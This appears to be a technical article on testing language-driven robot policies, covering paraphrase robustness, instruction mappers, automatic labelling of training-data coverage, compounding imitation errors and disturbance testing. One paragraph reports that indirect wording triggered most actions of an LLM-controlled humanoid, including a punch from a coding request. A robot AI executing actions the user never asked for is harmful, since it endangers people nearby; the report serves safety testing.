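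Ten pairs are a useful warning but a small sample for a claim about coverage. The paper names four skills (picking and placing, inserting, pouring, and exploring with a camera). If each skill could occur with each of the seven hazard categories, there would be 28 cells, and ten pairs could cover at most ten, or 36%.

### Deciding whether a rollout succeeded

Every test needs an oracle, a rule or judge that decides whether the rollout succeeded. A tester who only rewords a known request can reuse its oracle, provided the meaning stays the same. A new request needs a new oracle, and writing one by hand for each of several thousand generated instructions is impractical.

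Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing two runs instead of judging each one. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, propose five rules:

- replacing the verb with a synonym should leave the arm's path almost unchanged
- so should adding an object far from the target
- so should a small change in brightness
- negating the instruction, as in "don't pick the apple", should change the path
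- moving the target should change the path by a roughly corresponding amount.

For the first three rules, the test passes if the distance between the two paths is below a tolerance δ. The researchers compared 9,320 pairs of runs from five policies, two simulated robots and four tasks. They report that the method detected various kinds of failure, including some in runs that completed the task. They recommend using several rules, choosing the tolerance carefully, and running ordinary success checks as well.

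Choosing δ is difficult because successful paths also differ from one another. In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, most pairs of successful runs were 0.8 to 2.1 centimetres apart on average, while most pairs with one success and one failure were 1.7 to 8.2 centimetres apart. These pairs came from different policies, and the study used another distance measure, so its numbers can't be used directly to set δ. But if distances within one policy overlapped in a similar way, any tolerance would either miss some failures or flag some successful runs.

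The synonym rule also misses some failures. A policy that ignores the instruction, or makes the same mistake for both verbs, passes because it follows almost the same path each time. The negation rule would catch the policy that ignores the instruction, since its path wouldn't change when the user says "don't". Neither rule checks whether the robot did what the user wanted.

*MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM agents to split an instruction into small tasks and write a check for each one. For example, it splits "Store the bottle of water in the fridge" into opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the door. In tests on two simulated benchmarks, these checks detected about as many failures as the benchmarks' handwritten ones. They also identified the step that failed, which a check of the final scene can't do.

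This would help most with requests like sentence 7 in the table, where the user states the goal and the constraint clearly. MANGO assumes that instructions are clear, and its evaluation excluded ambiguous, incomplete and adversarial ones. Testers couldn't rely on it to decide which mug sentence 6 refers to. A tester who uses an LLM both to write the instructions and to generate the checks should have people review a sample, because the same misreading could affect both.

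### Mapping free speech to fixed commands

A developer can reduce the number of instructions the policy must handle by adding a mapper, which translates whatever the user says into one of a fixed list of commands. With 12 objects and six containers, the kitchen robot would need 72 commands. The tester could run all of them, and the policy would never receive an unfamiliar phrase. The mapper would still have to handle the full variety of language, but the tester could check it on text alone.

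Errors in the mapping then carry over to the robot's behavior. Li and colleagues matched each paraphrase to the most similar training instruction, and the match was wrong for a quarter of the restructured sentences on LIBERO-Spatial. They ran no rollouts with the matched instructions, but their other results allow a rough comparison for these sentences.

| Approach for OpenVLA | Approximate success on restructured sentences |
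|---|---|
| Give the sentence directly to the policy | 38% |
| Map it to the nearest training instruction first | 64% (estimate) |
| Train the policy on paraphrases | 79% |

The second figure assumes that the policy succeeds in 85.6% of correctly mapped cases and almost never in the others. The third is somewhat inflated because the training included restructured sentences of this kind. Even so, a simple mapper would probably outperform a policy only if the policy had not been trained on varied phrasing. The mapper's errors may also be more dangerous, since a wrong match makes the robot competently carry out a different familiar task.

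*Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 133,000 tests on four commercial robots in which an LLM interprets speech and another component turns its output into preset actions. Sometimes the LLM inferred a request the user hadn't made, for example by treating the mention of a street as an order to go there. In other cases, the LLM interpreted the user correctly but the second component misinterpreted its output. When someone asked a Unitree G1 humanoid to write code containing the term "straight_punch", the robot threw a punch. Indirect triggers of this kind set off 94% of the actions available on that robot.

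A mapper's test set therefore needs remarks that aren't requests, for which the correct output is no command. It also needs requests that don't fit the list. The 72 kitchen commands have no slot for "without touching the glass", so a mapper could turn sentence 7 into an ordinary sponge-and-sink command and discard the constraint. Rejecting the request or asking a question would be safer, though a robot that asks too often would be tiresome to use.

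### What logs of real requests would add

Testing a policy on generated paraphrases shows which wordings it can't handle, but not how often users say them. In LIBERO-Para, 72% of the sentences reword both the action and the object, and there is little reason to expect the same share among instructions people give in a kitchen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM wrote all their paraphrases.

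Average success depends heavily on how many instructions use unfamiliar object names. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 64.7% of the LIBERO-Para runs, where about half of the sentences change the object's name. Given the 48-point gap, it must have succeeded about 89% of the time with the familiar name and 41% without it. If only one in ten real requests used an unfamiliar name, average success would be about 85%. Researchers could check household logs to learn whether one in ten is realistic and which names people use.

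Logs are less useful for measuring success on rare phrasings. A wording that occurs once in 500 requests will appear only about twice among 1,000 logged ones. Two examples are enough to show that people use the wording but far too few to estimate a success rate, so the tester should write and run more examples of the same kind. Many other wordings will appear once or not at all, and estimating how many remain unseen is a separate statistical problem.

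Users also adapt to the robot. Someone whose robot fails on "range" may learn to say "stove", and "range" will then look rare in the logs. The tester should therefore keep failed, abandoned and repeated requests, and give extra attention to what new users say in their first few days.

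## Measuring training-data coverage with automatic annotation

Robot recordings usually contain images, motions and a short instruction, but no notes on the lighting, the table surface or what the objects are made of. To measure how well a dataset covers these factors, a developer has to label them afterwards. Labelling 100,000 demonstrations by hand, at two minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours. A vision-language model (VLM) can do most of this labelling.

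### From recordings to filled cells

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample frames from each demonstration.
2. Ask a VLM to name the scene type, objects, materials, lighting and task.
3. Translate its answers into a fixed vocabulary.
4. Count the demonstrations in each cell and list the empty cells.

Many systems carry out the first three steps to produce training labels, but a developer can also count these labels to measure coverage. *VLA-Δ* (2026) uses Qwen3.8 to split each video into stages, such as approaching and grasping, and to write structured labels. Another model outlines the objects, and people audit a sample. *RoboCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an object detector to find the items in each scene and an LLM to turn the results into a description. Its dataset contains over 180,000 demonstrations by two-armed robots.

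The labels can miss events shorter than the sampling interval. If the developer samples one frame every two seconds, a half-second slip has only a 25% chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

The prompt can also affect a VLM's annotations. If it includes the instruction "put the apple in the basket", the VLM may report an apple even though the picture shows a peach. In the checks described in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), the model Opus 5 therefore identified objects without seeing the task name. *RoboAtom* (2026) uses a VLM to review human labels and prompts it to judge colour and material from the object in the gripper, not from what remains on the table.

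The third step is necessary because VLMs use many names for similar things. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) obtained the labels "paved path", "paved road" and "road" during one outdoor run of a legged robot, and gave the full list of labels to a VLM to suggest categories. *X-World* (2026), which is about self-driving cars, instead fixes 50 labels in advance for weather, lighting, road surface and similar conditions. A fixed list keeps the denominator stable, but it needs an "other" value, or the VLM will force unfamiliar things into the existing categories.

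Merging labels can also erase differences that matter for safety. The glossary of Wu and colleagues sensibly merges "grab", "take" and "get" into "pick", but it also lists "spill" as a synonym of "pour", so a developer who used it to count accidents in her data would record each spill as a successful pour.

### How accurate the labels are

Human reviewers found that 84.2% of the object and scene descriptions in RoboCOIN were correct. Missed objects accounted for 11.2%, wrong locations for 4.4% and redundant objects for 0.2%. Missed objects make coverage look too low, which is safer than overstating it because the developer might only record some demonstrations she didn't need. The reviewers did not check lighting or materials, which are often harder to judge from an image.

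Labels can also change between runs. *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 labelled 87 demonstrations three times from identical inputs. The event type matched across runs in 93% to 94% of phases and the object in 86% to 90%, but the verb matched in only 63% to 70%. A glossary would remove some of this variation. Labels that match can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

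Human labels are an imperfect standard too. *MobileEgo Anywhere* (2026) compared automatic labels with human annotations of 50 sessions. The human annotations included 63 segments with zero or negative duration and 877 pairs of consecutive segments that overlapped. The automatic labels had no such timing errors, but that is not evidence that they named the right objects.

Audits are often too small to measure errors on rare attributes. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) used software to find negations such as "don't" in commands and reviewed 500 commands per dataset by hand. Fewer than 1% of commands contain a negation, so a sample of 500 would include about five at most. That is enough to confirm that negations are rare but not to estimate what share of them the software misses.

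### How label errors affect rare attributes

Suppose a developer has 100,000 demonstrations, of which 100 involve a transparent object. Her labeller catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 2,088 demonstrations, of which 90 are real cases and 1,998 are false ones. If the data contained no transparent objects at all, it would still flag about 2,000, and the cell would count as filled.

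| Demonstrations with the attribute | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total reported | Share of reported cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 10,800 | 83% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 46,000 | 98% |

The same labeller is good enough for common attributes but almost useless for rare ones, which are the most important to find in a coverage study. With these error rates and a vocabulary of 200 attributes, it would mark all 200 as present whatever the data contained.

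If the developer knows the error rates, she can correct the count:

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Here, s is the share of true cases that the labeller catches, and f is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. In the example, the formula gives (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.001, or 100 demonstrations, the correct number.

The correction works this well only because the example assumes exact error rates. In practice, the developer has to estimate f by running the labeller on demonstrations that people have confirmed contain no transparent object. With 1,000 of these, the margin of error on f is about 0.9 percentage points, so the corrected count would be 100 plus or minus about 990. Reducing the margin on the count to 100 would take about 97,000 checked demonstrations, nearly the whole dataset. Even if she knew both rates exactly, random variation in the number of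 false flags would leave a margin of about 99.

Checking the flagged demonstrations directly takes much less work. At 20 seconds each, all 2,088 would take less than 12 hours and yield 90 confirmed cases. If the developer only needs to know whether the cell is empty, she can check them in random order and stop at the first real case. She has a 95% chance of finding one within 68 checks.

She should also check a random sample of the unflagged demonstrations for missed cases. If she checks 1,000 and finds none, she can be 95% confident that the labeller missed fewer than about 300. She could then report that at least 90 demonstrations involve a transparent object and that the total is probably below 400.

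A second labeller would also help if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both would flag 81 real cases and only about 40 false ones. But if one model mislabels a shiny steel bowl as glass, another may well do the same, so people still need to check a sample of the cases that both flag.

### What attribute counts show about large datasets

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) is a collection of robot datasets from more than 20 institutions, and many VLA developers train on parts of it. Published counts of its skills differ widely. *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives 527 skills, while Wu and colleagues list 217 actions. *RoboBrain* (2025) counts 132 basic actions in 23 of the component datasets. Its count is lower partly because it covers fewer datasets, but the other two both describe the whole collection, so dataset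 selection doesn't explain the difference between them.

"Scene" is just as ambiguous. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports 564 scenes for DROID and uses "scene" to mean a distinct environment, so two kitchens count as two scenes. RoboCOIN has 16 types of setting, and a second kitchen doesn't increase that number. Both counts are useful, but a developer can't compare them.

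The distribution of demonstrations across categories is more informative than the number of categories. In BridgeData V2, a set of tabletop recordings, *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) finds 17 verbs across 27,271 episodes, but "move" and "put" account for 65% of the episodes. This count leaves out verbs with fewer than 30 training examples, so a coverage study using it would miss the rarest actions. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) covers 129 skills, but reports around 97,000 examples of pick-and-place, compared with over 50,000 of interactive tasks such as switching, dragging and using tools.

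Counting verb-object pairs reveals gaps that separate counts of verbs and objects miss. Wanna and colleagues found only 577 different instructions, built from 49 words, in the dataset for RT-1, an early Google robot policy. The dataset has many demonstrations of picking up a banana but none with an instruction to move one. The verb "knock" occurs mostly with cans. Across the datasets they studied, most objects appear with fewer than ten verbs. The researchers attribute some of these gaps to the robots' physical limits, but others seem arbitrary.

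More recent collections of human video are far more varied, though most of their categories are rare. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) describes one whose largest category, kitchen organisation, takes up 9.1% of the recorded time. Another 555 categories together take up 30.1%, an average of about 0.05% each. At that frequency, the labeller in the example above would produce about 40 false positives for every true positive.

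A random 100-hour sample of another collection, *Open-AoE* (2026), contains 175 verbs and 8,030 object names, which could form 1.4 million verb-object pairs. The sample has 32,407 distinct action descriptions, so if each names one verb and one object, they cover at most 2.3% of the pairs. Coverage of sensible pairs is higher, because many of the other pairs make no sense and some of the names are probably synonyms. Measuring it would require a cleaned vocabulary.

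Automatic annotation alone can raise a coverage figure. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that relabelling its dataset for a two-armed robot increased the number of unique instructions from 34 to 11,448. The more specific descriptions may well help a policy learn language, but relabelling did not change the robot's recorded motions.

### Whether more diverse data improve generalization

Experiments suggest that the variety of training data usually matters more than its volume. According to *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), performance in new settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of training environments and objects. More demonstrations in the same environment, or with the same object, helped much less. Policies trained on only 1,600 demonstrations (50 in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment) succeeded about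 90% of the time with new objects in new environments.

*Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports a similar result for models that predict hand movements. A model trained on more than 300,000 laboratory episodes did worse than one trained on about 10,000 episodes from everyday life. The researchers mainly credit the greater diversity of the everyday videos, but labelling may also have contributed. With the everyday videos, the predicted hand came within 8.8 centimetres of the target object on average when the researchers used their automatic labels, and within 14.1 centimetres when they used the original human annotations. With the laboratory data, it came within 17.6 centimetres.

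Developers can also select for variety in data they already have. Sirigiri, de Lara and Agia (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, chose subsets of demonstrations with high entropy, a measure of variety. Policies trained on these subsets succeeded more often than policies trained on random ones. This method compares whole trajectories, so it doesn't identify which attributes led to the higher success rate.

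### Attributes that always occur together

A policy can learn the wrong rule from data that contains every value of every attribute. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) describes a training set with six colours and six kinds of object in which every cube is red, every sphere is yellow, and so on. The set contains all 12 values but only six of the 36 possible colour-object pairs. A policy told to grasp the red cube could succeed by attending only to colour or only to shape. The researchers therefore test it on pairs missing from training. If it is told to grasp a red sphere and reaches for a red cube instead, it has probably relied on colour.

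Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, demonstrated it in simulation with three policies trained on OXE. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead performed a different task, picking up a Coke can. Both tasks are in OXE, but they come from component datasets with different cameras and backgrounds. The researchers conclude that policies trained on such data can learn to choose a task by how the scene looks and ignore the instruction.

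They measure how strongly an irrelevant attribute, such as the viewpoint, is linked to a relevant one, such as the object's position. For two equally weighted datasets that share no viewpoints or positions, the strength of the link is

4 / (C + 4)

C adds up the variety of viewpoints and positions within each dataset, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the link is 1, which means the viewpoint fully determines the position. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions, C is 8 and the link is 1/3.

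This formula makes variety within each dataset look more helpful than it is. In both cases, the viewpoint still identifies which dataset a demonstration comes from, and therefore the set of possible positions. The score falls only because the formula divides this shared information by a larger total. Filming the same positions from both sets of viewpoints would remove the link between viewpoint and position. In the experiments, though, greater variety within each dataset did reduce shortcut learning, as did making the two datasets more similar.

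Adding variety can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA policy, fell to zero on unfamiliar combinations of viewpoint and position. A coverage metric that counted viewpoints would have risen fivefold. The 2024 scaling study also gave each environment its own object, but it trained each policy on a single task, so the policy couldn't use the surroundings to infer which task to perform.

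A small amount of well-chosen data can break such a link. On a real robot, the researchers trained π0 on one object filmed from one viewpoint and another object filmed from a second viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, π0 succeeded in 20% of runs. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both viewpoints raised success to 75%. Adding artificial images of the original demonstrations from the other viewpoint instead raised it from 20% to 55%.

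To find these links, a developer should count single attributes, pairs and sometimes larger combinations. *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) measures the coverage of a robot navigation dataset by the distance, angle, speed and heading of obstacles. The data include almost 100% of the possible combinations of values for up to three of these factors, but only 62% for all four. Set-difference coverage lists the combinations in a planned test suite that the training data lack.

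### Other reasons a policy may not learn an attribute

An attribute may appear in the images without affecting the robot's actions. If a wine glass stands at the back of the table in 5,000 demonstrations and the robot never touches it, a labeller will correctly count 5,000 scenes with glass. The policy may learn to ignore glasses, but these demonstrations contain no examples of how to grip one. The developer should therefore also record whether each object was the target, the container, an obstacle or part of the background.

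The labeller may also rely on details that are missing from the policy's images. A VLM that receives full-resolution frames from three cameras may recognise a hairline crack in a mug that isn't visible in the single 224 by 224 pixel image the policy receives. To check for this, the developer can rerun the labeller on the policy's own images and see which labels disappear.

Finally, training may rarely or never use the relevant demonstrations. If 100 of 100,000 demonstrations involve glass and each training step draws 256 examples at random from equally long demonstrations, an example with glass appears about once every four steps. Developers also leave out some datasets and give others less weight. According to Xing and colleagues, the RT-X models used only 11 of the datasets in OXE. A developer should therefore calculate coverage from the data the policy trained on, weighted by how often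 training sampled each part.

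## Covering arm states and contacts while the policy is in control

Training data labels show which scenes and objects a policy was trained on, but not which positions its arm will reach. If human operators always lowered the gripper straight onto the mug and the trained policy drifts 2 cm to the left, its next image shows the mug from an angle that appears in no demonstration.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use a probability distribution to describe the states that a policy reaches through its own actions. Let dₜ be the distribution of states at step t if the policy has chosen every action so far. The average over all T steps of a rollout,

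d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

is the policy's state-visitation distribution, or the share of time it spends in each state. Demonstrations are samples from the human operator's distribution, while the policy's performance depends on its own. Nobody can calculate the policy's distribution without an exact model of the robot and the scene, so testers have to sample it by running the policy.

### How small errors grow

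The gap between these two distributions can make errors grow with the square of the task's length, as Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step as long as it stays in states the operator would visit. In the worst case, its first mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the chance of a first mistake at that step is at most ε. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

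ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

which never exceeds T²ε, the limit in the original theorem. With 200 steps and one error in 1,000, this comes to about 20 spoiled steps. If the policy recovered immediately from every mistake, it would be 0.2. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the first figure to 80 and the second to only 0.4.

Ross and colleagues note that some tasks reach quadratic growth. They also prove an upper bound of uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the growth is linear. But in this bound, ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, which ordinary demonstrations don't measure.

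DAgger extends the dataset's coverage to the states that the policy actually visits. The developer runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy visited, adds the answers to the dataset, retrains and repeats.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in error with task length, even if it can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more favourable result for experts who always act the same way in the same state. With n demonstrations and a suitable training objective, the squared distance between the policy's and expert's trajectory distributions is at most 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Task length doesn't appear in the bound, although longer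 tasks may require a larger set of candidates.

This problem is worse for robots because their motions are continuous, so a policy can't copy an expert's movement exactly, as it could a chess move. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially, even if the robot is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth. For example, a 1 mm deviation that grows by 5% per step reaches 13 cm after 100 steps. This is a worst case for smooth policies that choose one action at a time with at most simple randomness. Simple imitation avoids it if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path.

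### What chunks and corrective data change

Many VLA policies execute a chunk of several motions before taking a new observation, which can stop errors from compounding. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. A low-level controller that pulls the gripper towards each commanded position usually provides this stability. The benefit comes from executing several motions in a row, so predicting 50 and executing only one doesn't help. The guarantee is weakest when the task depends most on contact, because the controller can't return a mug that has slipped out of the fingers.

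Long chunks also have a drawback, since SmolVLA succeeded less often the longer it acted without a new image. Mohsen and colleagues tested only chunks of one, 25 and 50, so a length of five or ten might have done better than any of them. When they replaced part of the network with another design, the drop in success from executing 50 motions instead of one shrank from 22.0 points to 14.5. The best chunk length may therefore depend on the policy.

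Zhang and colleagues recommend corrective data where the system is unstable. The developer adds small random disturbances to the expert's motions but records the motion the expert intended, so the policy learns how to get back on course. Some demonstrations should stay undisturbed, because training only on disturbed ones can shift the policy away from the expert's path.

The noise doesn't have to reach every state, because it pushes the robot mainly in the directions in which errors would grow. The researchers also point out that a standard measure of coverage in reinforcement learning is already at its maximum for expert data, so it can't detect missing recovery data.

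### Counting joint positions

Dividing the range of each joint in a seven-joint arm into ten bins gives 10⁷ (10 million) cells. A 20-second rollout recorded ten times a second contains 200 states, so visiting every cell would take at least 50,000 rollouts, or more than 11 days of continuous running. Two such arms together have 10¹⁴ cells, which would take about 317,000 years to visit at the same rate.

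Even these figures are optimistic because they assume that every recorded state falls in a new cell. If a joint can turn through 340 degrees, each bin is 34 degrees wide, and a joint moving at 30 degrees per second takes more than a second to cross it. A rollout in which three joints move constantly at that speed reaches only about 50 cells. A policy that executes ten motions per chunk makes decisions in only 20 of the 200 states. Dividing each joint's speed into three bins as well would multiply the number of cells by 3⁷, to about 22 billion.

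Most cells don't matter. In many, the elbow would pass through the bench or the gripper would be somewhere it never goes during the task. The tester can discard these by checking for collisions and reachability, then divide the rest by task phase. For the kitchen arm, whose bench measures 90 by 60 cm, she might use the following cells.

| Phase | What she divides | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | gripper position in 10 cm cubes up to 50 cm above the bench, three tilts | 810 |
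| Grasp | gripper's offset from the object in 27 cubes of 2 cm, four wrist angles, fingers open or closing | 216 |
| Carry | gripper position in 10 cm cubes, held by body, rim or handle | 810 |
| Release | gripper's offset from the container in 27 cubes of 5 cm, the same three grips | 81 |

This leaves 1,917 cells, so the minimum number of rollouts falls from 50,000 to ten. She will need many more in practice because rollouts follow similar paths.

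The smaller grid leaves out how the arm is bent, which can affect what the policy does even when the gripper is in the right place. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, trained versions of GR00T N1.5 to pick up an apple with a simulated two-armed humanoid. From one starting pose, a policy tended to reach with its right hand even if the apple was on its left. When they changed two joints of the right arm to their values in a broadly similar pose, right-hand attempts fell from 7 of 8 runs to 0 of 4. The reverse swap raised them from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7, while changing two other joints had almost no effect. The samples are small, but the differences are large enough to justify recording joint angles as well as gripper positions.

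Finding the phase boundaries is another problem. *STAR* (2026), a method for steering VLA policies during execution, uses the gripper's recent movement. One of its signals is the change in displacement from one step to the next,

j = |(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) − (pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₂)|

where p is the gripper's position. If the gripper moves 2 cm per step and then stops dead, j jumps from zero to 2 cm. Such jumps often occur at transitions and contacts. But Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots*, treat similar jumps in a policy's commands as a sign of uncertainty. A phase detector based only on j could therefore mistake a hesitating arm for one that has touched something. In a simulator, the tester can check the detector against the true contacts.

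### Comparing measures of visited states

The tester can summarise the logged states in several ways. VLATest's trajectory coverage tracks where the objects lie, so it doesn't summarise these states.

| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied bins | which listed states the rollouts reached | a brief visit counts as much as a long stay |
| Distance to the nearest demonstration state | how far the arm strayed from the training data | the result depends on how she weighs centimetres against degrees |
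| Entropy | how evenly the arm spread its time | aimless wandering scores well |
| Coverage per phase | which part of the task lacks evidence | it needs reliable phase boundaries |

Entropy is −Σ p·ln(p), where p is the share of time in each bin, and raising e to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally used bins. If an arm gets stuck against a drawer, 181 of its 200 recorded states might fall in one bin and each of the other 19 in its own bin. The rollout then occupies 20 bins, but its entropy is 0.59, equivalent to only 1.8 equally used bins. The difference between 20 and 1.8 is a useful sign that something went wrong.

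A nearest-neighbour distance, such as 4 cm from the closest demonstration, means little without a reference value. The distances between demonstrations can serve as one. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* compared whole gripper paths and found that successful runs lay about as far from demonstrations of the same task as those demonstrations lay from one another. A tester can calculate this baseline by removing one demonstration at a time and measuring its distance to the rest. States much farther away than this deserve more tests. The study compared only gripper position, not orientation, contact or force.

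Coverage per phase is probably the best default because it shows which phases need more testing. Rollouts with 80% coverage overall could have reached 95% of the approach cells but only 20% of the grasp cells. The tester can then use distance within each phase to choose which missing cells to test first.

### Contact modes

Two states with identical joint angles can require different actions if the fingers grip firmly in one and slip in the other. A contact mode describes whether the surfaces at each contact point are apart, stick together, or slide against each other.

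With k possible contact points, there are up to 3ᵏ modes. Two fingertips have nine. A box on a table adds its four bottom corners, which makes six points and 729 modes. Many of these are geometrically impossible. A rigid box can't touch a flat table with exactly three corners, and if two corners stick, a third can't slide. Only 31 of the 81 modes for the four corners are possible, so the total including the fingertips is at most 279. Adding a second object or using a hand with five fingers makes the number grow quickly.

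Friction explains why sensors can miss the difference. A contact sticks as long as the sideways force is no larger than the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. A 400-gram mug weighs about 3.9 newtons, so each of two fingers carries half. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. If water halves the coefficient, that minimum doubles to 9.8 newtons. A gripper that presses with 7 newtons holds the dry mug and drops the wet one, yet the joint readings at the moment of lifting are the same.

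Cameras may not show a slip in time for the policy to respond. If each pixel spans 5 mm, a 2 mm slip is smaller than a pixel, and a policy that takes in one image per second can miss the start of a fall. The wrist may also hide the fingertips from one camera while the mug hides them from the other.

A force sensor adds information that images lack. In one test in *NeuroVLA* (2026), an obstacle blocked the arm's path. The force readings changed sharply, but a policy that relied mainly on vision kept following the blocked path. The NeuroVLA system, which reads force more than 200 times a second, steered around the contact point. However, a wrist sensor measures only the total force and torque, so different combinations of contacts can produce the same reading.

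The tester should therefore log contact modes separately and count transitions between them. Each contact point has six possible transitions, such as from sticking to sliding. A normal grasp and release includes only two, from apart to sticking and back, so a thousand smooth pick-ups may provide no evidence about slipping.

Success rates don't measure how well the robot performed the task. Valle and colleagues had three experts review 908 successful runs by three VLA models and found large differences in quality. In many successful runs from VLATest, the robot had dropped the object while grasping it, hit other objects or taken an inefficient path. The runs with drops may contain useful evidence of recovery, but only if someone has recorded the drop as an event.

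### Forcing the policy into unusual states

The simplest way to reach new states is to vary the starting posture. Jung and Park tested each policy from 17 poses, with 20 rollouts per pose. One policy succeeded in 61.5% of all runs but in only 30% from its weakest pose. After they collected demonstrations from two more poses, one on either side of the weakest, success from the weakest pose rose to 75%. Some of the gain, but probably not most of it, may be due to chance, because they picked that pose for its low score.

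An earlier comparison in the same study kept the amount of data almost constant. Policies trained on 306 demonstrations from two starting poses succeeded in 5.8% of runs across six test poses, or 14.2% with wrist cameras. With 304 demonstrations from eight poses, the figures were 63.3% and 72.5%. The datasets also differed in how pose related to the apple's position. In the two-pose dataset, each pose largely indicated where the apple was, so the policy could choose a hand from the pose alone. The eight-pose dataset paired every pose with apples on both sides. A developer who added poses but kept the link between pose and apple position might see a much smaller improvement.

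Start postures can't produce a slip halfway through a task, so the tester also needs to disturb the robot while it works:

1. Choose a phase and a disturbance, such as a push on the forearm, a nudge to the mug or a brief opening of the fingers.
2. Trigger it by an event, such as the mug leaving the bench, because a fixed time may fall in different phases.
3. Run each start setting with and without the disturbance.
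4. Record how far the arm or object moved, how long the policy took to resume the task and whether it finished.

A measure from *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) helps with the fourth step. It subtracts the motion the policy commanded from the motion the arm made. If the policy commands 2 cm to the left and a push limits the arm to 0.5 cm, the difference is 1.5 cm. The measure confirms that the push had an effect and shows when it ended. It wouldn't register a mug sliding through the fingers, so detecting slips requires object tracking or a touch sensor.

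The recovery rate is the share of disturbed runs that succeed, counted only for start settings where the undisturbed run succeeded. If 45 of 50 undisturbed runs succeed and 27 of the 45 matching disturbed runs also succeed, the recovery rate is 27/45, or 60%. If the policy acts partly at random, the tester should repeat both the disturbed and undisturbed runs. The tester should also report the rate for each phase of the task, because a policy that recovers from a push during the approach may still fail when the mug is on its side.

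Four phases, six push directions and two strengths make 48 cells. A filled cell shows only that the tester applied the push. The states the policy passes through afterwards depend on how it responds, so the tester needs to count them separately.

### Policies that rely too much on joint readings

A policy can memorise where its arm was during training and make too little use of the camera images. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. They then changed the table's height and ran 30 trials per setting.

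| What the policy received besides images | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings shifted to match the table's height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Readings, with random height noise added | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| No readings | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No readings, but two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most informative because correcting one number restored full success while the real table was still at the new height. The images therefore contained enough information, but the policy had tied its motions to the familiar gripper height. A grid with a single bin for "70 to 90 cm" would have counted all three heights as covered after the tests at 80 cm.

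Removing the readings isn't always the right response. Zhao and colleagues compared input formats on 45 kitchen tasks and found that supplying the current state as text raised pick-and-place success by 7.0 percentage points. For knobs and switches, the best format raised success by 3.3 points and another lowered it by 1.2. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) got its best results by feeding the state into the vision-language model, and suggests that feeding it directly into the action module makes the policy rely less on images. That may partly explain the pen result, but in the 45-task comparison a separate state network linked to the action module did almost as well on average as the text format. The narrow training data probably mattered too, since all the pen demonstrations used one table height, whereas the kitchen benchmark varies scenes and starting configurations.

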